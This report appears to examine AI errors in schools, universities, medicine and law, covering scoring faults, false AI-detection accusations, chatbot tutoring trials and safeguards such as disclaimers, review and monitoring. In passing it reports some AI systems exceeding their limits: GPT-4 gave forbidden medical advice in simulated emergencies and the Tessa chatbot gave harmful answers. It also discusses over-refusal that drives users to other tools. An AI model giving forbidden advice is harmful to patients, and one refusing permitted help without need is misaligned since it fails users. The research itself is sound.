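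In mid-July, a teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores looked wrong. On a second reading, one essay's score was off by one point, another's was off by two, and a third went from 0 to 6 out of 7. The contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays, and the problem was resolved in early August. The state sends preliminary results to districts so that they can report discrepancies, and this check worked here. But a teacher is much more likely to question a zero for a good essay than a mark that is one point too low, so the check could easily miss a small error that affected thousands of pupils.

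One known fault in the Massachusetts scoring system affected fewer than 1 essay in 500. This may compare well with human marking, although the figure does not show how often the system's ordinary scores differ from a good examiner's. For human marking, Ofqual estimated in 2018 that a student's chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given was about 96% in mathematics, but only 52% in A-level English language and literature.

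Government Technology reports that New Jersey has moved away from having both a machine and a human evaluate each piece of writing. It also reports that the Dallas school district has challenged thousands of AI-generated scores on Texas's tests over two years. The challenges do not show how many of the scores were wrong. A large district has the advantage of being able to contest scores in bulk, while a single family has to decide whether one essay is worth the trouble.

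### How accurate are AI-text detectors?

Universities have also used AI to decide whether students cheated with AI. Unlike plagiarism software, which can show the passage that a student copied, an AI-text detector gives only a verdict and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. Teachers can easily misread the score. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI. Turnitin, which many universities use, defines its score in *AI writing detection in the classic report view* as the share of the text that its software considers likely to be AI-generated. It shows no exact figure below 20% because false alarms are more likely there.

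Much of the distrust of AI detectors goes back to 2023, when Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on English-test essays by non-native speakers. Three tests from 2026 used newer detectors or much larger samples. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts by non-native writers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested two commercial detectors on applications to an American master's programme. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on passages by established bloggers, short-fiction writers and scientists. The table covers only texts written before ChatGPT was released or widely used, so a flag was almost certainly a mistake.

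| Test | Human-written texts | Detectors | Wrongly flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91 English-test essays by non-native writers | Seven in wide use in 2023 | 61.3% on average |
| Park and colleagues | Academic texts by non-native writers | 13 publicly available | 0% to 100%, depending on the detector |
| Isley and colleagues | Applications with at least five essays each | GPTZero and Pangram | 0.8% and 0.3% of applicants |
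| Epoch AI | 495 passages of about 500 words | GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai | 0%, 0% and 4% |

The choice of detector therefore matters a great deal. Park and colleagues used the same cut-off for every detector, which probably made some look worse than they would at their own settings. One of the researchers also works for the editing company that supplied the texts. But BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) also reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, while Pangram made almost no errors. A teacher who pastes an essay into a free website may be using a detector that makes many errors.

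Isley and colleagues found no higher rate of false flags among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. This is good evidence that the best detectors have largely overcome the bias seen in 2023, at least for essays of 250 words or more. Neither they nor Epoch AI tested Turnitin, so the question remains open for that detector. Turnitin has said that its rate of false flags differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

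*Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that in an outside test of Turnitin with 81 essays, the software flagged none of those written entirely by people. It was less accurate on essays that mixed human and AI writing. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* adds that the score was often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of the text, and consistently too low when AI had written 70% or more. A student who let AI polish a few paragraphs could therefore appear to have used it more than she did.

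Detectors also miss some AI text. In Epoch AI's test, they caught almost everything that models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author. For scientific writing they missed about a quarter. So a student who wants to cheat can make detection less likely by giving the model old essays to imitate, whereas honest students have no reason to take precautions.

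### How many flags are wrong?

Even if a detector wrongly flags few human-written essays, a large share of the students accused can be innocent. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table shows the results if a university runs 10,000 essays through it.

| | 10% of essays AI-written | 2% of essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 160 of 200 |
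| Human-written essays flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 98 of 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 38% |

In general, if *b* is the share of essays that AI wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of human essays that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that accuse an innocent student is:

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]

The detector is the same in both columns, but a flag is much weaker evidence where few students use AI. If a better detector lowered *f* to 0.1%, only about 6% of flags in the second column would be wrong.

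AI use now seems closer to the first column, or beyond it. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, cites Turnitin's figure that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 were more than 80% AI-written. But the software cannot detect whether the lecturer had allowed this, so some students who broke no rule would still be accused on the basis of accurate flags. More AI use makes each flag more reliable, but the number of innocent students accused falls only from 98 to 90.

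The risk also grows over a degree. A student who submits 30 essays, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has a 26% chance of at least one. The flags are probably not independent, since a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once may do so again. A few students would then have to defend themselves repeatedly, while most would never be falsely flagged.

### Accusations at Australian Catholic University

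Turnitin warns universities that its AI writing score should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions" against a student. Its guide *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* describes the score as a starting point for conversations about writing.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents from Australian Catholic University listed nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Emails and other documents indicated that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's AI-detection report alone. After the report marked 84% of one paramedic student's essay as AI-written, he asked for more evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Staff also asked students for notes and internet search histories to show that they had not used AI.

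The university called the figures "substantially overstated". It said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any that rested only on Turnitin's detector. The claim about Turnitin is hard to reconcile with the documents Bergin describes. The university declined to say how many students it had wrongly accused, so nobody outside it knows. The number of dismissed cases does not settle this, because a dismissal does not prove that the student was innocent.

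Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time, her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she did not get one. The university said that it regretted the delays and no longer asks for search histories. ACU (2025) announced that it would switch the detector off from 17 March 2025. Internal documents show that it had known of problems with the tool for more than a year by then.

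Switching a detector off leaves staff to rely on their own suspicions, which may be worse. Isley and colleagues gave admissions officers a roughly even mix of human and AI-written essays and asked them to judge which were which. Of the essays that officers thought were AI-written, GPTZero classified about a third as human. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* defends keeping the software and says critics wrongly assume that a high score automatically leads to an allegation. That position is reasonable if staff do look for other evidence.

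Suspicion of AI use can also harm applicants who are never accused. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI in applications, yet 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was probably AI-written. In the two previous years, each such essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for differences between applicants. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they believed to be AI-written. An honest applicant whose style looked suspicious could receive lower ratings too, and without an accusation she would have nothing to appeal against.

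### What courts and the ombudsman have decided

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for a history essay in November 2024 after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. He denied using AI to write it. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

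In January 2026 the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026). After making his report, the professor had sent an email that undermined it. The university had also ignored the parents' evidence, denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and let the official who issued the decision handle the appeal against it. The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin was accurate or whether Newby had used AI. Overturning the fairly mild penalty took 14 months and a lawsuit.

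The University of Minnesota expelled a student, Haishan Yang, for allegedly using AI in an exam, after faculty said that his answers showed signs of it. In February 2026 a state appeals court upheld the expulsion, finding substantial evidence for it (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*). A federal court had already dismissed a separate lawsuit. LCW's *Federal court upholds university's disciplinary process in AI misconduct case* explains that Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. Both outcomes depended largely on how the university had handled the case. Courts give universities wide discretion, so a student wrongly found to have cheated after a fair hearing may have no remedy.

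Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an ombudsman for higher education. The OIA's *Casework note* makes the university responsible for proving misconduct. It tells universities to understand the limits of AI detectors and to consider whether a student's disability or first language other than English could have biased their suspicions.

In two cases published in 2025, the OIA, a student ombudsman, found fault with how universities had handled evidence of AI use. In one, from its *AI and academic misconduct* summaries, an autistic student received a zero, even though the university had accepted that the student wrote an earlier essay that a detector had flagged. The panel had looked beyond the detector's report but had not properly considered the student's notes and planning. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered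 and found no misconduct. In the other case, the OIA found that a panel had misrepresented an international student's interview. The student had described using Google to look up synonyms, and the university treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase.

Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, uses the second case to argue that detection is unfair to international students. The newer tests weaken the claim that every detector is biased against them, but however good the software is, a panel can still treat them unfairly by misreading an interview. Delay also makes interviews less reliable. In a third case, the student said they could not remember the work well because they had submitted it so long ago.

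The OIA does not always side with students. It rejected a complaint from one who had admitted using AI in a dissertation without declaring it. It says it receives few complaints about AI, perhaps because many universities respond to a first offence with advice instead of a heavy penalty. Other students may accept a penalty they think is wrong because fighting it would take too long.

### Chatbots as tutors

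Teaching with AI can harm a student even when no one makes a wrong decision about them. The most influential study of this took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took a test without any help.

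The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three groups for the practice. Pupils in the first group had only their notes and textbooks. The second group could ask GPT-4 anything in an interface much like ChatGPT. The third group used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints rather than answers. Teachers had also supplied this version with the correct solutions and common mistakes for each problem.

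During practice, pupils with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the restricted one scored 127% higher. On the test, pupils who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the restricted one scored about the same as pupils who had never had it. Many pupils with the unrestricted chatbot had asked it for the answer. They did not think they had learned less, so a teacher would not have noticed the problem from their practice marks or their own impressions.

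The restrictions removed most of the harm, but the restricted chatbot did not raise test scores. It is unclear how much of the difference between the two chatbots came from the hints, because the restricted one also had the solutions, while the unrestricted one got the problems right only about half the time. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which reduces one source of harm but makes copying the answer more tempting. The tests came straight after practice, so the trial could not show whether the loss lasted.

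Later trials suggest that a well-designed AI tutor can improve learning. In 2025 Kestin and colleagues published *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. The students' median learning gain was more than twice as large with an AI tutor at home as in an interactive class on the same material, and they usually spent less time with the tutor. The course's teachers wrote worked solutions for the tutor, which took students through them one step at a time. But the trial covered only two lessons, and Harvard students may be unusually good at studying alone.

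A trial by Google and the education company Eedi, also reported in 2025, involved 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each message from Google's model before the pupil saw it. Pupils who had this help then solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, while those helped by human tutors without AI solved 61%. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, Google made the model, and the result is weak evidence about pupils using it without supervision.

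The strongest evidence that unrestricted chatbots do not always harm learning comes from Nigeria. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, published by the World Bank in 2025, De Simone and colleagues tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, mainly to practise English. Teachers chose the tasks and guided the pupils. Pupils offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who were not, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the teachers and the additional time may account for much of the gain.

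The trials differ in subject, age, model and length, and none isolates the effect of stopping the AI from giving answers. Together, they suggest that the effect on learning depends on whether pupils still have to do the thinking. Teachers can arrange this as well as developers can. A school that blocked all chatbots because of the Turkish result could deprive its pupils of a useful tutor, especially if they have no other help at home. If a school gave pupils accounts and did nothing else, homework marks might rise for a year before exams showed that the pupils had learned less.

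## Which measures keep use within the limits?

In the Turkish trial, pupils learned less with a chatbot that gave them answers, and redesigning the chatbot prevented most of that harm. Many organisations instead rely on telling people to be careful with AI. Researchers have tested some of the usual measures, often with disappointing results, while others are based mainly on expert advice.

### Disclaimers

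A disclaimer is a notice to users that an AI system can make mistakes or is no substitute for a professional. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought that disclaimers offer too little protection, and most of the experiments support this view.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT supported the other. Students who also saw ChatGPT's standard warning changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for students who didn't. But the students rarely followed the advice, so a warning could do little to make them more cautious. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial also can't show whether a warning helps people catch a clear mistake.

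Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a reminder to verify AI advice helped on one of two tasks. They asked 400 adults to solve logic questions and to estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong. On the logic questions, people resisted wrong advice 56% of the time with the reminder and 44% without it. They followed good advice about as often either way. The reminder did not clearly improve the bean estimates, and the researchers suspect that people would learn to ignore it if they saw it every day.

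Telling people to be more suspicious of AI advice can backfire. In the image-sorting experiments in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), people told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than people given neutral instructions. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies like these in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Cited sources worked better because they make checking easier, although in the dermatology study doctors often gave in to a wrong answer when a source only seemed to support it.

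Developers have dropped most of their medical disclaimers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put each of 500 health questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For questions about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Across all years, disclaimers were rarer in answers about emergencies (4.8%) and drug safety (2.5%) than in those about mental health (12.6%).

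The decline in disclaimers is real but probably matters less than it seems to. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice. They didn't count "consult your physician", which may be more useful to a patient. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any fixed notice in a consumer app. They recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, but the experiments give little reason to expect this to change what patients do.

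Patients need some protection from wrong answers. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a survey of 115 people in which 27% agreed that a chatbot's inaccurate advice about chest pain was accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but the scenarios also differed in other ways, so the survey can't isolate their effect.

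A disclaimer may not protect the organisation either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Technical restrictions

A developer can restrict a product to approved tasks instead of asking users to stay within them. Participants at the MHRA workshop suggested limiting answers to a set list of uses, switching off diagnoses in tools that are not for clinical use, and telling users to seek professional help when they describe something dangerous.

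The most reliable restriction is to leave a function out of the system. An AI scribe with no connection to the hospital's ordering system cannot order a test, whatever its model writes. Written instructions to the model are less reliable. Leading models in 2025 refused at least 95% of plainly unrelated questions, but GPT-4 gave forbidden advice in every simulated emergency.

A product that refuses too much may send people to a general-purpose model with fewer restrictions. The workshop's participants therefore wanted unregulated models to stop giving medical advice. That would remove the easiest alternative but leave people who cannot see a doctor with less help.

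### Do strict limits push people elsewhere?

Shastri (2025) reported in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois after the state banned AI therapy, but that many such laws did not cover general chatbots like ChatGPT. Another app, Earkick, stayed in Illinois but changed its description of its chatbot from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". By November 2026, seven US states had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder (2026) in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*.

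Such bans can also keep out products supported by some evidence. Shastri describes a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot from a Dartmouth College team, in which users had meaningfully fewer symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not use it. Staff monitored every conversation, so the result does not show that the chatbot is safe without monitoring. The trial's lead researcher complained that Illinois offers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective.

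None of this shows how many people switched to a riskier chatbot, but there are some measurements from Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and made more use of Tor, a network that can also get around blocks. But *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian software developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. It should hardly have fallen if they had all kept their access or found an equally good substitute. The block therefore probably displaced some use, but not all of it. Displacement may be greater now, because people refused by one chatbot have many others to choose from.

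People dislike refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users rated direct refusals far below full answers, and refusals with an explanation only somewhat higher than direct ones. The ratings don't show whether anyone would leave a chatbot because of refusals. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes people who recreated their AI companion on another company's platform, and some participants praised Grok for its relative lack of restrictions. But people who feel attached to a chatbot have an unusually strong reason to recreate it elsewhere.

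Professionals may be more tolerant of restrictions than other users. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received from the AI that sometimes withheld it, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgement. Others tended to accept less. If this carries over to medicine, restrictions would be less of a problem in a tool for doctors than in an app for patients. But participants judged their own expertise, and none of them could switch to a rival product.

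A person who does leave may find very different safeguards. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), users with suicidal thoughts repeatedly declined to seek outside help. The chatbots kept urging it in 2.6% to 99.9% of replies, depending on the model. A model that kept urging outside help did not necessarily ask about the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended outside help through almost all of ten refusals, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna was nearly as persistent and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the subject changed.

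Restricting an app can increase harm if the people it refuses turn to a less safe tool. Suppose, using invented figures, that an app would give dangerous answers to 4% of the questions outside its scope, and a general-purpose chatbot to 8%. If the app refuses 1,000 such questions, it avoids 40 dangerous answers. But if more than half of those questions are then put to the chatbot, it gives more than 40 dangerous answers. This calculation does not count the people who would have benefited from a correct answer. A clinic can improve the result by offering an alternative after each refusal, such as a call from a nurse.

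### Human review

Review becomes a formality when the reviewer lacks time, independent information or real freedom to disagree. An organisation can design the work so that people check more of the faulty outputs and notice more of the faults in them.

One measure is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This lets them notice a disagreement, but they still have to work out who is right. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, yet without a reminder people resisted wrong advice on the logic questions less than half the time. Across all the groups, their accuracy rose from 36% alone to 46% with advice, but it would have reached 62% if they had always sided with whichever of the two was right. They also gained more confidence when they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right to, so a reviewer's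 confidence is a poor sign that the review worked.

Bo and colleagues also tried leaving out the AI's conclusion, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. This raised resistance to wrong advice on the logic questions from 44% to 63%, but people took significantly longer. When estimating the number of beans, some also ignored good advice.

Having a person judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can take as long as doing the work without AI, so it suits a few serious decisions better than thousands of routine letters. For example, an insurer could have a doctor decide on a claim before seeing the software's recommendation to refuse it, and send the claim to a second doctor if the first disagrees with the software. The order matters less when the AI is usually right. In a trial of American doctors using GPT-4, those who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well as those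 who saw it after forming their own.

### Finding out whether reviewers are looking

Reviewers have trouble staying alert when they rarely find errors. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says that if nothing is ever wrong, "your brain will tune out". The consultant Leigh Coney recommends planting errors in AI outputs, recording whether reviewers find them, and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Coney also suggests rotating the work between teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" and having outsiders look for errors that the usual reviewers missed.

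These are recommendations, not test results, but planted errors can measure how often doctors catch mistakes, which a signature cannot. Suppose a clinic plants 50 errors over several months and doctors catch 40. The best estimate is that they catch 80% of such errors, with a plausible range from 67% to 89%. The planted errors must resemble the dangerous real ones, such as a missing allergy, or the estimate will be too high. Doctors who know about the test may also read more carefully, but that benefit would last only as long as the test. The clinic also needs a dependable way to remove every planted error before a letter goes out.

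Managers also have to allow enough time. If a proper check takes three minutes and a doctor has two hours for 60 letters, she can properly check at most 40 of them, even if she is told to be more careful. Hall gives the example of an AI system that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. He warns that companies are tempted to report only the three minutes. A fair account of the time saved would subtract the time spent checking. A hospital could also look for letters that doctors approved too quickly to have read.

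### Training

Training in how AI works seems to offer limited protection against AI's errors. In the trial that NEJM Clinician describes, doctors who had 20 hours of training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors, though they might have done even worse without the training. A doctor can know that some answers are wrong without knowing which ones, and training doesn't give her more time to check.

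Teaching people where a particular AI tends to fail seems to work better than a general course on hallucination. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people given such a description were better at spotting the AI's errors in three different kinds of task. A clinic could show its doctors ten real mistakes by its own AI scribe and update the examples after each new version. The evidence for this approach is promising but thin.

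### Supplying an approved tool

If staff use shadow AI because they have nothing else, a good approved tool should reduce that use. The American survey of health workers supports this, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports that a lack of approved tools may lead people to use unapproved ones. Wolters Kluwer (2026) adds that clinicians may go back to the tools they prefer if they have no say in which ones are approved.

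Providence, a group of 52 American hospitals, gave its 120,000 staff a private chatbot instead of banning ChatGPT. In *Why Providence created its own ChatGPT* (Becker's Hospital Review), the group's chief information officer argues that people will use such tools "regardless". That is a sensible reason to try an approved tool, but it doesn't show that staff stopped using the others.

An approved tool can replace shadow AI only for the tasks it covers. Dana-Farber, an American cancer centre, lets staff use its own GPT-4 system for administration and research but not for direct clinical care. The restriction may well be right, but a doctor who wants help with a diagnosis still has a reason to open ChatGPT on her phone. Even staff who like an approved tool may keep using others. In the Nuffield Trust's survey, about a quarter of the GPs who used an AI tool from their practice also used one they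 had found themselves.

The most impressive figure comes from Aona AI's *How an Australian Healthcare Organisation Reduced Shadow AI by 92.8%*, which credits software that the company sells. The software also blocks unapproved prompts, warns users and redirects them, so the fall can't show what supplying an approved tool would do alone. Some staff may also have moved to personal phones, where software on a work computer could not detect their AI use.

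To test whether an approved tool reduces unapproved use, a hospital could give the tool to half of its departments, chosen at random, and measure unapproved use in all of them. An anonymous survey would help count use on personal phones.

### Rules and penalties

Courts have begun to ask filers to state that their citations are accurate. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Lawyers already had a duty to check, but a written statement reminds them of it and makes a later excuse harder to believe. The statement does less to stop someone who sincerely trusts a chatbot. Courts could also ask filers to say where they read each case, or could check citations automatically, since GPT-5 found every invented case in a test on real briefs.

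The American cases in Charlotin's database rose from 1,058 at the start of June 2026, by UNC Law Library's count, to 1,492 in October, which seems to show that penalties don't work. But the count can rise even while people become more careful, as this invented example shows:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 0.5% | 0.2% |
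| Filings with an invented case | 500 | 800 |
| Share of these that courts notice | 20% | 50% |
| Reported cases | 100 | 400 |

The number of reported cases quadruples even though the error rate falls by more than half. A falling count would not prove that penalties work either. Researchers could instead check every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after Florida's change, and do the same in a state that kept its old rules.

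The usual fines may still be too small or too rare to deter lawyers. Suppose a lawyer saves an hour worth $300 by not checking a brief, and that this leads to a $3,000 fine one time in 50. The average cost is $60, so a lawyer who thought only about money would skip the check. If the same fine came one time in five, the average cost would be $600. Many lawyers worry much more about their reputation or licence than about a fine, but that worry also depends on the chance of getting caught. Professional penalties don't apply to people who represent themselves.

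Penalties can also lead a company to withdraw a product or merely describe it differently, as Ash and Earkick did after the Illinois ban. A company would have more reason to make its product safer if it were fined for lacking evidence or skipping review than if it were fined for offering the product at all.

### Monitoring and stopping rules

Monitoring can catch scope creep if someone compares actual use with the approved purpose. A clinic that approved an AI scribe for transcribing adults' routine appointments could pick 300 records at random each month and check the task, user, patient, setting and what happened to the output. If all 300 were within the limits, the true share outside them would probably be below 1%. The clinic should also read the requests the system refused. Many refusals of the same harmless request would suggest the limit is too strict.

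The system's logs record only what happens in that system. Bluesight, which sells software to hospitals, points out that records of logins and access to patients' files do not show what staff paste into a chatbot in a web browser. A hospital can also monitor browsers on work computers, but staff may object, and the monitoring will not cover personal phones.

Staff can report uses that the logs don't capture. Participants at the MHRA workshop suggested a system for reporting devices used outside their intended purpose, modelled on how people report security flaws in software. They thought clinicians could act as "smoke detectors", because patients may not know what a product is for. They also wanted makers to check customer reviews for signs of such use. The UK's legal duty to monitor devices after sale doesn't cover products that are not medical devices, so a hospital that buys such a product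 should write monitoring into the contract.

A small number of reports may mean that little is going wrong or that people are afraid to speak up. If a clinic's logs show 40 uses outside the limits and staff reported only two of them, reporting caught 5%. Staff will probably report more if their reports can't get a colleague punished for an honest mistake.

Reports and logs help only if someone acts on them. NEDA withdrew the chatbot Tessa within days of seeing its harmful answers, whereas Australian Catholic University knew of problems with its AI detector for more than a year before switching it off. A rule agreed in advance for when to stop using a tool makes such a delay harder to excuse.

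Chance alone will produce some bad weeks, so the clinic needs to choose its threshold carefully. Suppose an auditor rereads 200 of the clinic's AI letters each week and normally finds four or five faulty ones. If the clinic pauses the system whenever the auditor finds ten or more, it will pause needlessly about once in 67 weeks. If the error rate doubles, the clinic will have a 39% chance of pausing the system each week, so it will usually catch the problem within three weeks. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more needless pauses, during which patients lose a useful service. The clinic should act on a single dangerous error, such as a tenfold overdose, as soon as it is found.

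The table compares the measures by the failure each addresses and the evidence that it changes behaviour.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimers | Users forget that AI can be wrong | Weak; most experiments found little or no benefit |
| Technical restrictions | Use for tasks nobody approved | Good for functions left out entirely, mixed for instructions to a model; little is known about where refused users go |
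| Judgement before seeing the AI's answer | Reviewers adopt the AI's view | Mixed; many people still give way |
| Planted errors | Reviewers stop looking | Expert advice; they measure attention directly |
| Time set aside for checking | Staff sign work unread | Mostly reasoning; too little time makes full checking impossible |
| General AI training | Users do not understand AI's faults | Weak; trained doctors still followed bad advice |
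| Training on a tool's known faults | Users check the wrong things | Promising but limited |
| Approved tools | Shadow AI | Weak; surveys and a seller's figures |
| Certification and penalties | Lawyers and others file unchecked work | Unclear; case counts cannot settle it |
| Monitoring and stopping rules | Scope creep and slow responses to harm | Expert advice and individual cases |
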